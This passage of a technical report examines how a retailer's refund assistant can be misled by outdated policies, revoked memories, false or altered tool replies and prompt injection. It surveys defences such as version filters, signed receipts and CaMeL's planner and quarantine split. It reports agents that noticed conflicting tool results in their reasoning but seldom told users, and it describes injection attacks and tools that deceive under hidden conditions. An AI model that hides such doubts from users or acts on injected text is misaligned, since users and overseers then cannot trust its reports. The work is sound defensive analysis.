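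Dates alone had little effect on any of the models. Once the context stated when the old rule stopped applying, the two large models switched answers almost perfectly. This makes sense because "2024" at the top of a refund policy does not show whether the limit changed in 2025, in 2026 or never.

The retailer should therefore add a line to the old policy saying that it stopped applying on 31 December 2025. The harness has to attach that line to every passage it copies from the policy. A small model may still ignore it. When asked about their status, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but when told to follow the document, it still answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded, so its warnings were unreliable. Software should compare the dates instead of the model, because it can do so without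 error.

### Why "newest wins" fails

The simplest software remedy is to rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the four best matches and scores each of them:

score = ½ × similarity + ½ × recency + ⅒ × replacement wording

Similarity is the cosine between the document and the question. Recency is the document's year, scaled so that the oldest document in the index scores 0 and the newest 1. The last term is 1 if the document explicitly mentions a replacement and 0 otherwise. With correct dates, the re-ranker cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, but the rates were still 53% to 61%. Without dates, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document.

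Correct dates can also produce the wrong result. Suppose the retailer's index holds the 2024 policy, the 2026 policy and a draft for 2027. Their recency values are 0, ⅔ and 1, so recency adds about 0.17 more to the draft's score than to the score of the policy in force. The policy in force can make up that difference only if its cosine similarity is 0.33 higher, which won't happen with two versions of the same text.

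In December 2026, all these documents could be newer than the policy that should decide the €840 refund:

| Document | Date on the file | Limit without approval | Why it does not decide the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft policy for discussion | October 2026 | €1,500 | Nobody has approved it |
| Approved policy for next year | November 2026 | €300 | It takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Exception for Irish shops | June 2026 | €1,000 | The customer bought from a French shop |
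| Chat message about a higher limit | Last week | €1,000 | Its writer has no authority over refunds |
| 2024 policy, moved to a new file system | November 2026 | €1,000 | It ceased to apply on 31 December 2025 |

*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, describes a case in which a manager asks about an employee's leave. The search returns an outdated page, the agent's memory contains an exception once made for somebody else, and the employee's location has a stricter rule. The agent should apply the current policy and the local rule, and refer any request for an exception to a person.

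Earlier tests may have made choosing the newest document look like a better strategy than it is. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, examined two of these tests and found that nearly all the misleading documents were older than the right one, so a model could do well by picking the latest. They built a harder test from 144 questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% correctly when given only the right evidence and 64.6% when outdated pages were added. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when some of the added pages answered a slightly different question, and many of those pages were newer than the right one. Adding fabricated claims and old claims republished under new dates, with the web addresses hidden, reduced accuracy to 34.0%. Re-ranking by relevance and date barely changed these results.

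Hu and colleagues also found that swapping the dates on documents lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. This seems to conflict with the finding that dates alone do little, but the two studies gave models different tasks. Hu and colleagues gave models several documents to choose between, while Ahmed and colleagues gave them one document and changed the date of the question. Models can apparently put documents in date order but can't tell from a single document's date whether its rule still applies.

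### Scoring authority as well as age

A ranking could give official documents extra weight, so that a recent rumour does not beat a policy. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed a system called SmartVector that does this:

score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × freshness + 0.25 × confidence + 0.15 × links to other documents

The freshness score halves every 30 days. The confidence score starts at a value based on the authority of the source, 0.90 for a policy document and 0.30 for a chat message. It also halves every 30 days and is adjusted for use and feedback. Each document has the dates when it starts and stops being valid, and a link to the document that replaces it.

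Xu tested SmartVector on 60 invented company-policy topics with four versions each, some accompanied by a recent chat message that gave a wrong value. SmartVector put the right document first in 61.7% of cases, compared with 31.2% for ordinary similarity search. On questions about what the rule had been on a past date, SmartVector scored 70.0% and similarity search 1.7%. But both methods scored 61.9% on the questions with a misleading chat message. Removing the confidence component raised SmartVector's overall score to 66.7%, which Xu attributes to that component favouring authoritative documents that were often older.

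The formula has a more basic problem for the retailer, which is that a recent chat message will usually outrank the refund policy. On 1 December 2026 the policy is 334 days old, so its freshness is about 0.0004 and its confidence has fallen to the minimum of 0.01, unless feedback has raised it. A five-day-old chat message has a freshness of 0.89 and a confidence of 0.27. These two components put the message about 0.29 ahead of the policy, and similarity can add at most 0.35 to either score. The formula also fixes the freshness of an expired document at 0.05, so from mid-May onwards the expired 2024 policy would count as fresher than the one in force.

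Xu recommends adjusting the weights for each collection, and a longer half-life would reduce the distortion. But a policy applies in full until it expires, so a yes-or-no filter suits it better than a score that declines gradually.

### Filtering by version and approval

VersionRAG stores the document and version each passage came from, works out which version a question concerns, and searches only that version. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested it on 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about five amended UK laws. With GPT-5.4-mini writing the answers, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 94.4% on software and from 24.5% to 74.8% on law.

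The full system also stores a graph of how versions relate and a record of what changed between them, but a company may not need all of this. On the software questions, a plain filter on document and version scored 85.5% and the graph without its record of changes scored 86.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The record of changes helped mainly with questions such as when a feature first appeared, because the answer may not be in the text of any single version.

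Stuhlmann and colleagues put versions in a single sequence, which does not cover a French and an Irish policy that are in force at the same time. They also leave the dates when laws are in force to future work. Those dates are most of the retailer's problem. A customer who wants a refund won't mention a policy version, so the harness has to work out the right one from the facts of the case.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) filters out old policies before search. A reviewer approves each version for use by AI systems, and search covers only approved, current versions, so drafts, rumours and archived policies never reach the model. ContextNest also logs which version an agent reads. In the paper's example of a system without these controls, a purchasing agent approves a supplier under an archived risk threshold. An auditor discovers this six months later, but there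 is no record of which version the agent read.

In a test of 30 questions designed to expose stale versions, ContextNest passed 97% and ordinary keyword search passed 90% to 93%, a difference of only one or two questions. ContextNest used about a third as much input text as keyword search. In a second test, Sulpovar and colleagues repeated 50 identical searches. A typical similarity search returned different sets of documents for 80% of them, while ContextNest returned the same set every time. A retailer using the similarity search could therefore apply different rules to two customers with the same case on the same day.

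ContextNest's design is a stronger argument for it than this small test, because the model can't follow a document it never receives. But the design depends on people publishing new policies. If nobody publishes the 2026 policy, the 2024 policy remains approved and current, and the assistant will apply it every time.

### Old rules in the assistant's memory

Correcting the document store does not correct the assistant's memory. If the assistant saved a note in 2025 that refunds up to €1,000 need no approval, the note will still be there in 2026 unless something removes it or marks it as outdated. *PLACEMEM* (2026) uses almost the same example, in which a support agent stores an outdated refund policy and later receives the corrected one. Replacing the stored sentence does not remove any summaries or cached material that the system made from it.

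Many memory systems keep old facts but mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark has any effect. They loaded five systems with a revoked policy and its replacement, then had agents built on nine models make decisions that depended on the policy. In one scenario, the revoked policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000. No system enforced revocation in every case. Two systems, one of them only after a setting was changed, returned both policies and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

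The mark failed because applications normally copy only the text of a memory into the model's context and leave its status in the database. Shen and colleagues built a guard between the agent and the memory. It withholds records that are revoked or that conflict with their replacement. The guard works when the memory system lets it read the mark or when the old record and its replacement contain incompatible values.

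Marking a record as out of date can also leave copies of its content marked as active. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) examined 89 sets of retrieved memories that contained a record the agent should not use. In 35 of them, another record still marked as active repeated the old value. Keeping only the newest record on each subject found none of the 26 retracted plans that an agent needed to know about. The study did not score the agents' final answers, but in their earlier *Fortunate Recall* (2026), withholding retracted facts did improve answers. The system was right in 37.5% of such cases, compared with 7.5% for a rival that withheld nothing, because the model more often declined to answer when it had no valid fact.

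An agent could instead check a remembered rule against its source before acting, but agents rarely choose to. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six memories and let them look up the sources of two. One memory contained a prohibition that a later record had withdrawn. The agents followed the outdated prohibition in 116 of 150 cases, usually without checking it. When the experimenter assigned one of the two look-ups to that memory, 145 of 150 decisions matched the current record. In a later experiment, telling agents to start by checking any memory that limits a possible action worked nearly as well.

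The retailer can avoid most of this by not storing refund limits in the assistant's memory. The assistant can remember that a customer prefers email, but it should look up the refund limit each time.

### The record a policy needs

A filter needs facts that the text of a policy often leaves out. The retailer can store them in a short record for each version:

| Field | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
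|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of refunds | Head of refunds |
| Scope | Refund approvals, all shops | Refund approvals, all shops |
| Effective date | 1 January 2024 | 1 January 2026 |
| End date | 31 December 2025 | None set |
| Successor | 2026 policy | None |
| Approval | Finance director, November 2023 | Finance director, November 2025 |
| Limit without a manager's approval | €1,000 | €500 |

A policy then applies to a case if somebody with authority has approved it, the case falls within its scope, and

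effective date ≤ relevant date ≤ end date

with no upper bound if there is no end date. The harness applies this test before the relevance search, so the model sees only policies that passed. If no policy passes, or if two pass and disagree, the assistant holds the payment and asks the owner. For the Irish exception, the record should also state that it overrides the general policy in Irish shops, or every Irish refund between €500 and €1,000 will stop for review.

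The successor field helps catch mistakes. If a policy has a successor but no end date, somebody forgot to add the date, and software can report this before the mistake affects a customer. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) uses a similar link in agent memory to distinguish a replaced fact from one that is merely irrelevant to the question.

The policy's owner needs to decide what "relevant date" means, because the effective dates alone don't determine it. Suppose a customer bought goods for €840 on 18 December 2025 and requests a refund on 9 January 2026. If the purchase date counts, the €1,000 limit applies and the assistant can pay the refund. If the date of the refund decision counts, the €500 limit applies and a manager must approve it.

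An approval limit controls what the retailer's staff and software may pay out, so it makes sense to apply the limit in force on the date of the decision. A return period is a promise to the buyer and should normally follow the date of purchase. The January request may therefore need the return period from the 2025 terms and the approval limit from the 2026 policy. A system that hides every old document from the assistant would get the return period wrong. The scope field should state which date counts, for example "refunds decided on or after 1 January 2026, whatever the date of purchase". Under that wording, the assistant holds the €840 refund for a manager's approval. If it had paid the same refund on 30 December 2025, the payment would have been correct and an investigator should not count it as an error.

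Tests of this filter need refunds between €500 and €1,000, where the two policies differ. Both policies require approval for a €1,200 refund and neither requires it for a €300 refund, so an assistant using the wrong policy would still pass a test with either amount. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026), which has 80 company-style policies, each in a current and a superseded version, doesn't give credit for outdated evidence just because it supports the answer. The retailer should likewise record which version the assistant used and whether it paid the refund.

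### Who pays for a wrong answer

Having the right policy on file does not protect a company whose chatbot has given a customer the wrong one. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. According to its reply, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

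Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer and that the correct rule was on its website. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments, holding that the company was responsible for all the information on its site and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of it over another. He found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

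Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not determine why its answer differed from the policy page. The case therefore does not establish that an outdated document caused the error. The tribunal based its decision on the airline's lack of reasonable care and on Moffatt's reliance on the answer. On that reasoning, the retailer faces a greater legal risk from an assistant that quotes an old return period than from one that quotes an old approval limit, because customers rely on return periods when deciding what to buy and seldom know that an approval limit exists.

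## Checking tool results that may be wrong or altered

If the approval tool wrongly returns "approved" for the €840 refund, an assistant that follows the right instruction and applies the current policy will still pay a refund that nobody approved. Its reasoning is valid, but one of its premises is false. The assistant would pass tests of the order of authority, because it obeyed the instruction that should govern the refund. A filter for hidden instructions would not flag the tool's reply, because it contains no instructions and "approved" is a normal result.

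### Four ways a reply can be false

A bug in the tool might make it fetch the record of a different refund, one that a manager did approve. The assistant can cause the same error by sending the wrong refund number to a working tool. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted tool calls with wrong values into half-finished tasks and found that agents tended to trust the reply and carry on. Task completion fell by 2.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 10.6 to 23.3 points for six open models that are now old.

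A tool can also work correctly but report its results badly. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found this in a research system that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses. The tools' output text left out search limits and caps on the number of results, so the agent gave users wrong or incomplete information. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examines the whole chain of agent, connecting software and tool, because the tool itself is not always at fault.

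Someone may build a tool to return false replies, perhaps only for certain customers. An attacker or a faulty program may also change a correct reply on its way to the assistant. Or a tool that works properly may read a corrupted source. If an employee has entered a false approval under a manager's name, the tool will report that approval exactly as recorded.

The assistant receives the same word in all four cases, so reading the context more carefully will not reveal which one occurred.

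### How often models accept false results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools: a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that summarises documents) and a program that runs code. For each tool, they took a correct result and changed only the part that mattered to the answer.

In the search test, a model rewrote web results for 418 factual questions. One version contained a plausible error, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. Another gave the answer to an unrelated question, so that the chancellor was "11", and a third used an invented name or an absurd number. For the sub-agent, Yang and colleagues replaced a main claim in summaries of 45 papers and novels, or added a false one. For the code tool, they set 300 arithmetic problems and replaced each number *o* in the output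 with

*s* × *o* × *r* or *s* × *o* ÷ *r*, where *r* = 1 + *p*/100

Here *p* sets the size of the error, from 1 to 100 for a plausible error and from 101 to 10,000 for a gross one. The value of *s* is 1 or −1, so half of the results also had the wrong sign.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the model's final answer used the false content, out of the runs in which a tool returned it. A high rate is not always a fault, because tools exist to supply what a model doesn't know. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. These are the averages for plausible errors:

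| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

No model resisted false results from all three tools. The four GPT models in this test solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems without the tool, but adopted its false result on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the false calculations but 67.7% of the false search results, so a model that resists false results from one tool may still accept them from another.

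Models accepted implausible errors less often, though still too often. They adopted false calculation results of plausible size in 56.3% of runs when the sign was right and 14.7% when it was wrong. In 12.6% of search runs, they accepted answers to unrelated questions, such as "11" when asked about the chancellor. A false "approved" contains no similar clue that it is wrong.

Errors from different tools also combine. On 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, average accuracy was above 98% when both tools returned correct results, but fell to between 20% and 26% when both returned false ones.

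A smaller test covered four frontier models on 90 of the search questions:

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

Each model answered each question once with the tool and once without, so the figures are rough. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

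Anyone repeating this test should send the false result through the real tool, because a tester who pastes it into the chat could easily conclude that an unsafe assistant is safe. Six models adopted false calculations in 40.2% of runs when the code tool returned them, but in only 1.8% when the user stated the same number in the prompt. The two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model could run code, so the gap does not measure trust in tools alone.

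### Doubts that do not reach the user

Models often notice that something is wrong without warning the user. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models adopted a plausible but false calculation. The smaller model mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs and the correct value in 73.0%, but it never warned the user. The larger model mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of its 173 runs and warned the user in 12.

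Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that used false search results or calculations contained a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer-30B, and without that model the figure is 1.5%. Reasoning summaries from two GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, in 4% to 15% of runs, but a summary may omit doubts that were in the full reasoning. Yang and colleagues also counted doubts about rounding and formatting as conflicts, so some of the Qwen models' doubts may have been minor.

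Nearly every model called the code tool more often when its results were false, so an operator could involve an employee when a model calls the approval tool repeatedly for one refund. Where the model's reasoning is available, software can also check it for stated doubts before releasing a payment.

Neither signal is likely to catch much in the refund case, because the assistant has nothing to compare the reply with. A model can work out a logarithm itself, but it can't know from its training whether a manager approved a refund this morning. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) reports that false tool results cut an agent's accuracy on 31 mathematical problems from 100% to 72.4%, and that making the agent reflect on its work restored it to 100%. Optional checks helped only when the agent chose to use them. These results are of limited use for the refund case, because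 an assistant that reflects on a false approval can only reread the same word.

### Prompts, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried three added instructions on six models. One told the model to compare results with its own knowledge, one to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and one to disclose conflicts to the user. The table gives the adoption rate for plausible errors, with accuracy on correct results in brackets:

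| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

They prefer the instruction to verify, because comparing also made models doubt correct results. The instruction takes very little effort to add, but it does not solve most of the problem, and its benefit depends on the model. On arithmetic, it cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3% but did not lower Gemma-4-31B's.

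Reliability labels on search results had a smaller effect. When instructed to consider the labels, models adopted 70.3% of false results marked "low" and 74.9% of those marked "high". Naming the source made even less difference, with rates of 72.2% for results labelled Reuters and 72.0% for those labelled Reddit.

Further training did not solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues trained three open models to prefer answers that resisted a false result, but this lowered adoption of false results by at most 4.7 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on successful examples, some of which showed a model resisting false results, raised its adoption rate from 68.8% to 78.6%. These training sets had only a few hundred examples, so a developer with more data might do better. Developers could also build on the finding that a simple classifier, using the models' internal activations, distinguished true from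 false calculation tool results almost without error.

### Tools that behave well until it matters

A company might try out a new tool before trusting it. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a trial is enough when the tool is designed to deceive. Its benchmark, TRUST-Bench, has 1,970 episodes adapted from five existing test suites. In each episode, an agent probes a tool three times and then proposes a final action, which a defence must execute or reject. The harmful tools behave plausibly during the probes and do damage only if the final action meets hidden conditions. Each harmful case is paired with a safe one that has the same task and interface but keeps a review, audit or safe-mode requirement in place.

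The matched cases matter because a defence could otherwise do well by rejecting everything. If *A* is the percentage of harmful actions accepted and *R* the percentage of safe actions rejected, the score is

*G* = max(0, 100 − 2*A* − 1.5*R*)

| Defence | Harmful actions accepted | Safe actions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard on Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| VISTA-Guard on Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 18.8% | 62.6 |
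| GPT-5.4 as a judge, full record | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| ToolShield | 100% | 0% | 0 |

VISTA-Guard is Yan and colleagues' own defence. It combines warning signs from the probes, such as mismatched identifiers, with the details of the final action. Both are necessary, since the Llama version rejected 89.0% of safe actions when it received only the details of the final action.

The comparison favours VISTA-Guard, because Yan and colleagues trained it on episodes of this kind but did not train GPT-5.4 or ToolShield on them. On unfamiliar types of tool, VISTA-Guard accepted 2.4% of harmful actions but rejected 25.5% of safe ones, so a retailer with similar results would hold up about one legitimate payment in four. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the episodes rather than collecting them from real systems, that three probes are few, and that the benchmark leaves out attackers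 who adapt. In one published example, two of the three probes produced consistency warnings. The defence would have much less evidence against a tool whose false results produced no such warnings.

The retailer should therefore not rely heavily on a successful trial of an approval tool. A tool that returns true answers for 50 test refunds may still return a false one for the refund its maker cares about.

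### Hashes and signatures

Cryptography offers a stronger but narrower check. It starts with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always has the same hash, and changing even one letter changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor can treat texts with matching hashes as identical.

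A hash alone does not protect a reply in transit, because someone who changes "not approved" to "approved" can calculate a new hash and send that as well. The sender has to add something an attacker can't calculate. One method, HMAC, mixes a secret key into the hash. The recipient repeats the calculation with the same key and compares the results. The two systems have to trust each other, because anyone who has the key to check a reply can also forge one.

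A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The sender signs with a private key and publishes a second key that can only check signatures. RSA, an older scheme, shows how this is possible. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the reply is 4. The sender raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The signature is 16. The recipient uses the public key to reverse the calculation:

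16³ mod 33 = 4

This matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If somebody alters the reply and its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. Many newer systems use Ed25519, which uses different mathematics but also pairs a private key with a public one.

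A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true. If someone has falsified the approval database, the approval system will still sign the false record.

### Signed receipts

A signature is also less useful if it covers the response but not the request. An attacker could save a genuine signed "approved" from one refund and present it for another. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a design that prevents this for language-model services. The service hashes the request and the response separately and signs a statement that links the two hashes. Before hashing, it puts both into a standard form so that changes in spacing or field order don't affect the hashes. The request can include a random number, which helps the recipient detect an old response, and a flag that requires the service to fail rather than return an unsigned response.

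Guan has built a prototype and tested it locally. AEX does not prove that an output is true, and a malicious signer's signature proves only that this signer made the statement. The same design would suit the retailer's approval tool, with the refund number and amount in the signed request.

A harness can also issue receipts itself. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the software that runs each tool, not the model, creates a record of the call with hashes of the input and output, the time and an HMAC. The model has no access to the HMAC key, so if it claims to have checked an approval but never called the tool, no valid receipt will exist. In the published format, the HMAC covers the two hashes but not the separate field for the number of results, so an auditor should check which fields a receipt protects before relying on them.

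*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing into a separate program between the agent and its tools, which issues receipts recording whether each call succeeded, failed, crashed or never ran. A second component compares the agent's claims with these receipts. In 60 live tests it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 legitimate replies, too many for a busy refunds desk. Maxwell excludes tools that falsely report success, because the receipt would simply record the false report.

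A signed receipt from the harness shows only what the harness received. If an attacker changed the reply before it arrived, the receipt will record the altered version. To detect that change, the retailer needs the approval system to sign the reply before sending it.

### Signed tools and what vendors offer

Publishers also sign their tools' software, which is easy to confuse with signing a tool's replies. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed text-recognition tool that did its job but also leaked data. It kept a salary sheet from one request and, during a later request, sent it to a service it was allowed to contact. A security program from Meta blocked direct transfers to unapproved addresses but failed to stop this leak in every trial. The signature proved only who had published the software. Aun and colleagues studied leaks rather than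 false replies, but a publisher's signature would also cover a hidden routine that returned "approved" for chosen customers.

Commercial vendors only partly support signed exchanges. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed four vendors' documentation as of May. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning so that its servers can recognise it when a customer sends it back. Google does something similar, including for tool calls, and its Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. OpenAI can enforce the format of tool calls but does not sign them, and Amazon's Bedrock service logs calls without signing each one. None of the four offers cryptographic proof of where a retrieved document came from.

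Anthropic's and Google's signatures protect only the model's side of the exchange, so the retailer needs its own way to authenticate what its approval tool returns.

### Checks in order of cost

The easiest check is for format and range. The harness can do it in ordinary code if the tool returns a full record instead of just the word "approved". For the €840 refund, the record should contain the right refund number and amount, and the name of a manager whose approval limit is at least €840. The approval should also be later than the customer's request and not in the future. This check would detect that a tool had fetched the record of another refund, but not that someone had forged every field.

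Checking a signature adds little delay, though the retailer has to set up and protect the keys. If the check fails, the harness should hold the payment and report the failure, because calling the tool again might hide an attack.

A second independent source costs more because somebody has to build and maintain it. The retailer might require each manager to approve refunds in a separate system that the approval database's administrators can't edit. The harness would then pay a refund only if both systems showed that it was approved for the same amount.

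Asking a manager is the check that takes the most time. If the tool returns 600 approvals a month and each takes two minutes to confirm, confirming them all would take 20 hours a month. If the retailer asks only when the two systems disagree, and they disagree in 2% of cases, it would take 24 minutes.

| Cause of the false "approved" | Format and range | Signature from the approval system | Second independent source | Manager |
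|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fetched another refund's record | Detects it if the record shows the refund number | Misses it unless it covers the request | Detects it | Detects it |
| Dishonest tool | Misses a careful forgery | Misses it if the tool holds the key | Detects it | Detects it |
| Reply altered in transit | Misses a careful change | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Corrupted approval database | Misses a careful forgery | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |

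The retailer should concentrate its most thorough checks on replies that release money, because a customer who wrongly receives €840 is unlikely to report it. A false "not approved" also does harm, but the customer will usually complain and the retailer will find the error.

### When a second source is not independent

Two sources are independent only if a fault that corrupts one would not affect the other. Suppose the approval tool returns a false "approved" for 1 in 1,000 unapproved refunds, and a second source has the same error rate. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong for one unapproved refund in a million. If half of the errors come from a database that both sources read, both will be wrong for at least 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

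Calling the same tool again is the weakest kind of second source. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) distinguishes a result that is false once from one that is false every time. A retry can return a correct result in the first case, but in the second the retry can be wrong too. A nightly copy of the approval database has a similar weakness, because it will contain any false entry made before the copy.

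A second model adds little if it reads the same text as the first. In one of Jeffries's tests, verifying models accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90 when the tool's output left out key facts, and rejected them 90 times out of 90 after Jeffries repaired the wording.

Web sources need particular care because many sites republish the same article. Maxwell's software treats near-identical pages as one source. It detected every set of lightly edited copies, but only 40% of sets in which about 30% of the wording had changed, and none of the moderately rewritten sets. Three differently worded pages may therefore all come from one mistaken report.

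Even a manager's confirmation is not an independent check if the assistant supplies all the information. A manager who receives the message "This refund has been approved, please confirm payment" will probably trust it and confirm. The harness should instead send the refund number, the amount and the original record, and ask whether the manager personally approved the refund. It should use the manager's address from the staff directory, because a forged record could contain a forged address.

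## Limiting what untrusted content can make the system do

Even a careful retailer should expect a letter, an old policy or a false tool reply to mislead its assistant eventually, but it can limit in advance how much harm a misled assistant can do. If the payment software requires an approval before releasing €840, a letter that misleads the assistant is not enough to get the money paid.

### Why enforce authority in ordinary software

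Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on agents in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* and found that many designers separate the model that decides from the software that acts. They argue that agents are safer when the structure of the system enforces boundaries than when the operator relies on a prompt. The tests described earlier support this, since even the best models sometimes broke the order of authority. A program that checks a payment against a limit applies the same rule every time, whatever the letter contains.

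The main objection is that assistants are useful largely because they can read something and then decide what to do. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept that a planner with no access to untrusted content is severely restricted when the right action depends on that content. Somebody also has to write rules for each tool, which becomes impractical with large collections of third-party tools.

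The strongest models also resist standard attacks well without extra software. In tests reported in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 injections with no added defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity, because adaptive attacks in a large exercise had some success against every frontier model tested. The case for separation is therefore strongest where a single failure is expensive, as with payments.

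### One model plans and another reads

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives only trusted instructions and chooses which tools to use. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as "summary 1", and the privileged model can refer to the output by that name without seeing the text.

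Suppose a user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model summarise them and send the result. If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, the quarantined model may write an odd summary, but it can't send an email, and the privileged model never sees the instruction.

The split protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. If the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in a chat channel and write to him, text in the channel could lead the quarantined model to return someone else's address. The assistant would then follow the user's plan but send the message to the wrong person.

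### CaMeL: a program with a record of every value

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds protection for those values. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the message to Bob, the program reads the channel, uses the quarantined model to get an email address and sends the message to that address. The privileged model writes the whole program before anything reads the channel, so text in the channel can change the address but can't add a step.

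Another piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools. It records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, an ordinary function that examines the tool, the values and their records, then allows or denies the call. A policy could block messages to any address extracted from the text of a public channel.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) retested CaMeL on 57 of AgentDojo's banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks. Another model rewrote the attacks over six rounds for each target.

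| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but it also stopped the model from completing many of its tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it prevented five successful attacks out of 389 and lost 17 of the 40 tasks that the model could otherwise complete. An operator would accept that tradeoff only if one successful attack could do great damage.

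How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends on the setup and the model. Its planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a full description of the output format to every tool. With these descriptions, CaMeL lowered completion on 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

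CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long job can fail at its last step because nobody planned for an approval. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs. It turns the program into a map of the possible paths and tests each path against rules such as

AG(send money → ¬(recipient untrusted ∨ amount untrusted))

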